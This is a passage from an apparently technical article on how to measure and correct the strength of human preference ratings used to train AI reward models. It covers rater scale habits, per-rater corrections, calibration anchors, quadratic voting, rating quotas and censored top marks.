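To recover the unit, the rule needs a prize whose value doesn't depend on the prompt, such as the cash prize described earlier. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that the usual economic models with payments measure everyone's values in dollars, which makes it natural to add them. A lottery can also work without money if each prize combines answers to both prompts. The rater could choose between the accurate answer to one prompt with a spelling slip in the answer to the other, and clean spelling with a 1% risk of the dangerous answer. But the choice has consequences only if someone sometimes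 receives the dangerous answer.

### Comparing one rater's strengths with another's

Putting all of one rater's prompts on a common scale still doesn't make that rater's numbers comparable with anyone else's. Developers have to choose a convention for comparing raters, and their choice can determine which answer wins.

Suppose two raters give four answers these values, each on their own scale from 0 to 1:

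| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Second rater | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the developer adds these numbers, B wins by 1.05 to 1. If the developer first divides each rater's numbers by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do, A wins by 2.35 to 2.12. The first rater's values are less spread out, so dividing by the standard deviation gives their one strong preference more weight. The raters' choices between gambles could not show which total is right.

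Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use the 0-to-1 convention but call it arguably ad hoc. Kim (2013) also uses it in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* and accepts that it may not justify comparisons between people. Kim's main result avoids the problem by assuming that every voter's values come from the same distribution, so a rule that is better on average for one voter is better on average for all.

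Kim's result also shows that a truthful group decision may need little information about preference strength. With three options, the rule that beats every ranking-based rule gives a voter's favourite 1 point, the worst option 0 and the middle option one of two fixed scores. The only strength information this rule uses is whether the middle option is nearer the top or the bottom.

Another approach gives people equal influence without treating their feelings as equally strong. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021) proposes a procedure that improves a shared outcome over many rounds. Every participant starts with the same number of tokens and spends them to increase the weight of their preferences in particular rounds. The number of tokens needed depends on how much the change harms the others. A participant who multiplies all their reported values by ten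 gains nothing, because the tokens limit their influence.

Braverman proves that honest reporting is nearly optimal if participants spend their tokens almost as well as they could have in hindsight. The procedure has no general proof of convergence, although an organiser can check whether a particular run converges. Equal token budgets make the organiser's assumptions clear, and they give a rater who cares deeply about everything no more influence than one who hardly cares at all.

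### Personal habits on the scale

People also differ in how they turn a judgment into a mark. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) describes some raters who use only the ends of a scale and others whose ratings cluster around a few marks. A middle mark attracts people to the centre, but leaving it out forces them to take a side and can make opinions look more polarised.

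Raters can differ a lot in how they use even a three-point scale. In *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that help passengers at transit kiosks, two people scored the same 100 items from 0 to 2. One gave the top score 89 times, the other 78 times, and the automated scoring 73 times. A top score from the most generous rater therefore carries less information than one from the others.

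Raters' scale habits matter most when different people rate different prompts. Suppose one rater uses the whole scale from 0 to 100, and another uses only 60 to 80. The true ratio of the medical gap to the spelling gap is 100 to 1. If the second rater rates the medical prompt and the first rates the spelling prompt, the recorded gaps are 20 points and 1 point, a ratio of 20 to 1. If they swap prompts, the gaps are 100 points and 0.2 points, a ratio of 500 to 1.

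Mishra and colleagues tested whether higher marks reliably meant greater harm. People from different demographic groups rated AI-generated images from 0 to 4, and trained experts judged the same images safe or unsafe. For some groups, a higher mark didn't consistently mean the experts were more likely to have called the image unsafe. Among East Asian raters, for example, that likelihood didn't rise steadily between marks 1 and 3. These raters still separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did.

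Their marks weren't necessarily wrong, because the result depends on whose view of harm serves as the reference. When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the other crowd raters instead of the experts, groups of Black raters had the lowest agreement. They warn against using their measures to exclude groups. But uneven marks are still a problem for any correction that only shifts or stretches a rater's scale, because neither change can make them even.

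Uneven steps distort strengths even when they leave the order intact. Suppose a rater reports the square of each value, so the medical answers receive 1, 0.49 and 0. The order is still right, but the accurate answer's lead over the vague one grows from 0.3 to 0.51 and becomes the larger of the two gaps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found the same pattern in research on wellbeing. It reanalysed more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, allowing for the mildly uneven scale use that its experiments had found. The effects almost always kept their direction, but their relative sizes became unreliable.

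### How much does per-rater correction help?

The usual correction is the z-score, which subtracts a rater's average from each rating and divides the result by the rater's standard deviation. *QoNext* (2025), a study of how users experience language models, applied it to 15,768 ratings on a five-point scale and converted the results back to a 1-to-5 range.

Z-scores are comparable across raters only if the raters saw similar material. Suppose one rater sees only pairs like the accurate and dangerous answers, with values of 1 and 0, and another sees only pairs like the clean and misspelled ones, with values of 1 and 0.99. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.005, so z-scoring turns every gap into 2 for both raters, which repeats the worst loss in the first table. Developers can avoid this by giving each rater a large random mix of prompts.

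Z-scoring can also remove real differences in judgment. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) kept people's raw probability estimates because someone who never goes above 95 may never be certain. That argument is stronger for probabilities, where 100 has a fixed meaning, than for ratings of answer quality.

A more careful method lets the data determine how far to correct each person. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used ratings from 1,394 people who had scored language model answers from 0 to 100. For each person, the method fits a line

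score = slope × predicted reward + offset.

The offset measures how generous the rater is, and the slope measures how widely they spread their scores. A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so the method moves it towards the average rater's line. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the error variance of the estimate. If τ² is 100 and V is 100 after five ratings, the weight is 1/2, so a rater who seems 20 points more generous than average gets a correction of 10 points.

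Correcting both offsets and slopes reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.5%, and correcting only the slopes by 0.7%.

Most of the improvement concerns rater offsets, which cancel out when one of a rater's scores is subtracted from another. It therefore helps less with measuring preference strength than it seems to. Only the slope affects the gaps between a rater's scores, and we can't tell from the ratings whether a rater with a steep slope uses the scale more freely or cares more.

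The method also needs at least five ratings per person, and predictions became worse for 28% of raters. On MultiPref, which uses ordinal ratings, the improvement was only about 0.5%.

### Shared examples as anchors

If everyone rates a few of the same cases, a developer can compare their scales directly. Suppose two raters score a minor factual error and a serious one. The first puts them 20 points apart and the second puts them 50 apart. If both raters see the same difference between the cases, 20 points on the first rater's scale equals 50 on the second's, and the developer can convert their other ratings to a common scale.

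Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for surveys in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, using calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. Among about 3,350 online workers, they found substantial differences in scale use, which were related to demographic characteristics.

The conversion depends on assumptions that Kaiser (2026) states in *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. One is that any two people's scales differ only by a shift and a stretch, which the uneven marks in the safety ratings call into question. Another is that people perceive the calibration cases in the same way. That is plausible for questions with an objective answer, but raters may score a rude joke or a piece of medical advice differently because they really disagree, and the conversion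 would then erase the disagreement.

Some teams use shared cases to train raters rather than to estimate each rater's scale. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three annotators separately scored the same five conversations, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on how to read the instructions before rating the remaining material. Such a meeting can remove misunderstandings, but five cases are too few to estimate each person's scale on every quality, and raters may defer to whoever argues most confidently.

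Anchors are most useful for addressing the lack of a common unit across prompts. A form could define 0 as a particular piece of dangerous advice and 1 as a flawless answer, and use those definitions for every prompt. A sincere rater would then give the misspelled answer 0.99. Raters would need a fine scale, and they would have to resist the habit of spreading out their scores for whichever two answers they are comparing.

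### One budget for many items

A developer can limit the total preference strength a rater can express, instead of correcting ratings afterwards. Raters then have to decide which preferences matter most, which also puts ratings for different prompts on one scale.

How votes are priced affects how raters report preference strength. Suppose a rater has 100 credits to spend on three comparisons, with preferences of strength 1, 0.3 and 0.01, and each vote moves the result by the same amount. If every vote costs one credit, the rater does best by spending all 100 on the strongest preference. Quadratic voting prevents this by charging n² credits for n votes, so the second vote on an item costs 3 credits, the third 5 and the tenth 19.

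A rater with strengths u₁, u₂ and so on then wants to maximise u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … while v₁² + v₂² + … stays within the budget B. The best numbers of votes are proportional to the strengths:

vₖ = uₖ √(B / (u₁² + u₂² + …)).

With 100 credits, the rater casts 9.58, 2.87 and 0.10 votes. Each extra vote takes more credits than the last, so the rater stops adding votes sooner when the preference is weaker.

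Allowing only whole votes distorts the proportions between preferences. In the example, the best combination within the credit budget is 9, 4 and 1, because the leftover credits go to extra votes on the weaker preferences. The slip gets a ninth as many votes as the dangerous answer, which still greatly overstates its strength, though much less than an equal share would. Allowing fractional votes would solve this.

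The budget also replaces the rater's own unit of preference strength, so a rater whose preferences were all ten times as strong would cast exactly the same votes. A rater who receives ten spelling slips and one who receives ten dangerous answers will both spread their 100 credits evenly, giving each item about 3.2 votes. A budget therefore makes strengths comparable within a rater's batch, but two raters' votes are comparable only if their batches are similar and the developer wants the raters to have equal influence.

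### Does quadratic voting measure strength better?

Most evidence comes from opinion surveys, which usually ask people to mark how strongly they agree or disagree on a Likert scale. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned American voters to express their views on ten policies with either a seven-point scale (1,095 people) or 100 credits (1,048 people).

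| | Seven-point scale | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Skew, background checks for gun buyers | −1.61 | −0.31 |
| Skew, equal pay for women | −1.43 | −0.24 |
| Average voting time | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Revisions per person | 1 | 5 |
| Completion rate | 68% | 65% |

Skew measures how lopsided the answers are, and a symmetric distribution has a skew of 0. On the ordinary scale, many people chose the extreme answer in favour of equal pay. Under quadratic voting, the answers were more spread out and people revised them more often. But the budget prevents people from giving extreme answers to every question, so a drop in extreme answers doesn't prove that the answers are more accurate.

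A better test is whether the answers predict what people do. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) assigned 3,551 Americans to one of three survey methods, which were a Likert scale, a Likert scale with a second question about personal importance, and quadratic voting with 100 credits for ten issues. Participants could then donate part of a possible $100 prize to groups on either side of the gun control and immigration debates. Four months later, some could also write to their senators, or reward or punish another participant for that person's political donations.

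Quadratic votes were more closely tied to behaviour than Likert answers were. Moving from one end of the answer scale to the other went with a change in gun control donations that was 0.59 standard deviations larger under quadratic voting than under the Likert scale. On the four later measures, the relationship between answers and behaviour was at least twice as steep under quadratic voting. Asking about importance made it at most 50% steeper, and that improvement was not statistically clear.

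The scales may explain part of the difference. Few people cast more than seven votes on an issue, so the ends of the quadratic scale represent rarer and stronger opinions than "favour a great deal" does. Cavaillé and colleagues also report that the noise grew along with the signal. About 6% of people dropped out under quadratic voting and 1% under the other methods.

Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) summarises similar experiments, in which people said how much of a possible $35 prize they would donate to various causes. Quadratic votes matched the donations better than Likert ratings did, and medium and large budgets worked better than small ones. In a preliminary third experiment, two variants did not do significantly better than a Likert scale: a budget where every vote used the same number of credits, and quadratic voting without a budget. That fits the theory, since using the same number of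 credits for every vote rewards putting them all on one item, and without a budget the number of credits used has no effect.

The votes in these surveys didn't decide any policy, so people had no material reason to spread their credits sensibly. They may have done so because the interface made them think about trade-offs. The questions were also about familiar political issues. A labeller comparing hundreds of pairs would have to remember earlier pairs, or go back and revise their ratings, to spend a budget well.

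### A required distribution of ratings

A developer can also fix how many times a rater may use each mark. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, explain why this can make honesty worthwhile. (This is a preprint of their 2007 paper.)

In their example, two people repeatedly choose between options a and b. For each decision, a person's preference for b over a is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The organiser wants to pick whichever option has the higher total. In a quarter of decisions, the two people disagree and one cares more, so the organiser should pick that person's option. But if they decide one question at a time, both will always claim a strength of 2, and the organiser can only toss a coin when they disagree.

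Now suppose they face 100 such decisions, and each person must report every value exactly 25 times. Someone who reports a 2 where their true strength is 1 has to give up a 2 elsewhere. Swapping the two reports makes them more likely to win where they care less and to lose where they care more. If they expect the other person to behave similarly on both decisions, the swap can only hurt them.

Some false reports remain because real preferences won't match the quota exactly. Someone may have 29 decisions with a true strength of 2 but a quota of 25, and must then misreport four of them. The share of forced errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions. For any one value, the typical mismatch is about 4.3% of decisions when K is 100, and 0.43% when K is 10,000. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the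 original paper but confirmed that the share of false reports vanishes as the number of decisions grows.

Under the mechanism, each person only reports which of their own decisions matter more. It doesn't require payments or compare one person's feelings with another's. A quota also prevents many scale habits, since a rater who likes the top mark can't give it to 89 items out of 100.

But the developer must supply the sizes of the strengths. If a labeller has to mark exactly 10 of 100 pairs "much better", the labels show which ten preferences are strongest, while the developer needs to know from elsewhere whether those are typically three times or thirty times as strong as the rest. The proof also assumes that the decisions are independent. If the ten strongest preferences in a batch are all about spelling, the labeller must still mark them "much better".

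### Repairing rounded and missing ratings

On a form with five levels, a misspelled answer that a rater values at 0.99 is nearest to the top mark. If a thousand raters all hold that value and choose the nearest mark, the misspelling will not affect their ratings. Averaging helps only if raters draw the line between marks in different places. If those lines are spread evenly between 0.75 and 1, about 4% of raters will choose 0.75, and the average will be 0.99. However, measuring the gap of 0.01 with a standard error of half its size would take roughly 100 ratings of the misspelled answer.

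Developers can correct for blanks more easily if they record them separately from zeros. Suppose ten raters value the vague answer at 0.7 and three of them skip it. Entering 0 for those three lowers the average to 0.49, while leaving them out keeps it at 0.7. Leaving them out works only if the raters who skip an answer value it as much as those who rate it. Under the quadratic lottery, raters lose the least by skipping when they consider the answer nearly as bad as the worst one, so the average of the remaining ratings will probably be too high.

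### Reading the top mark as "at least this much"

On a scale from −3 to 3, a sincere rater reports any strength above 3 as 3. The developer can therefore treat a 3 as censored data, meaning a lower limit on the rater's strength of preference rather than an exact value.

A simple censored-data model assumes that reported strengths would vary around a predicted strength μ in a bell curve with standard deviation σ if the scale had no end. For a rating below 3, training rewards predictions close to it. For a rating of 3, training rewards a high probability that the strength is 3 or more, which is

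Φ((μ − 3)/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With σ = 1, a prediction of 2 gives a probability of 16%, 3 gives 50%, 4 gives 84% and 5 gives 98%. Ordinary regression would penalise a prediction of 5 for missing the recorded 3. The censored model slightly prefers 5 to 4.

A single top mark can't show how far beyond the end of the scale the strength lies, because predictions of 5 and 12 fit it almost equally well. The model has to infer that distance from other ratings. If 84% of raters give a pair the top mark, the model infers an average strength of 4 when σ is 1 and 5 when σ is 2. The developer can estimate σ from pairs in the middle of the scale, but must then assume that raters vary just as much about extreme cases. If every rater chooses the top mark, the ratings for that pair set no upper limit on its strength.

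The model also has to assume the shape of the curve beyond the end of the scale, where there are no ratings. Fabian and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar issue in research on life satisfaction. A common model for graded answers, the ordered probit, assumes that satisfaction follows a bell curve and estimates the borders between marks. When the reported answers also follow a bell curve, this amounts to assuming people use the scale evenly. The estimated distances between marks therefore depend on the assumed curve, which the answers alone can't confirm.

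Finally, a censored model assumes that raters choose the top mark because their preference is strong. If a rater chooses it out of habit, the model will treat ordinary preferences as possibly enormous ones. Developers would need to correct for each rater's habits first, or ask a follow-up question on a wider scale whenever a rater chooses the top mark.

### What the reward model keeps

Any strength information that remains can still be lost if the developer reduces the ratings to choices before fitting the reward model. Regression preserves the reported proportions, including any errors in them. If the developer has rescaled each prompt separately, the reward model will be fitted to a gap of 1 for the slip.

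The usual accuracy tests can't detect this because they check only the order of the answers. In Raj's experiment, the reward model ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly both before and after the correction for personal scales, even though its predicted scores improved.

Such corrections can still affect the final language model. Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new language models on those pairs. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. The first figure comes from a single training run, and both measure only how often the models favour the right answer, so we can't tell from them whether the models learned how much better that answer is.
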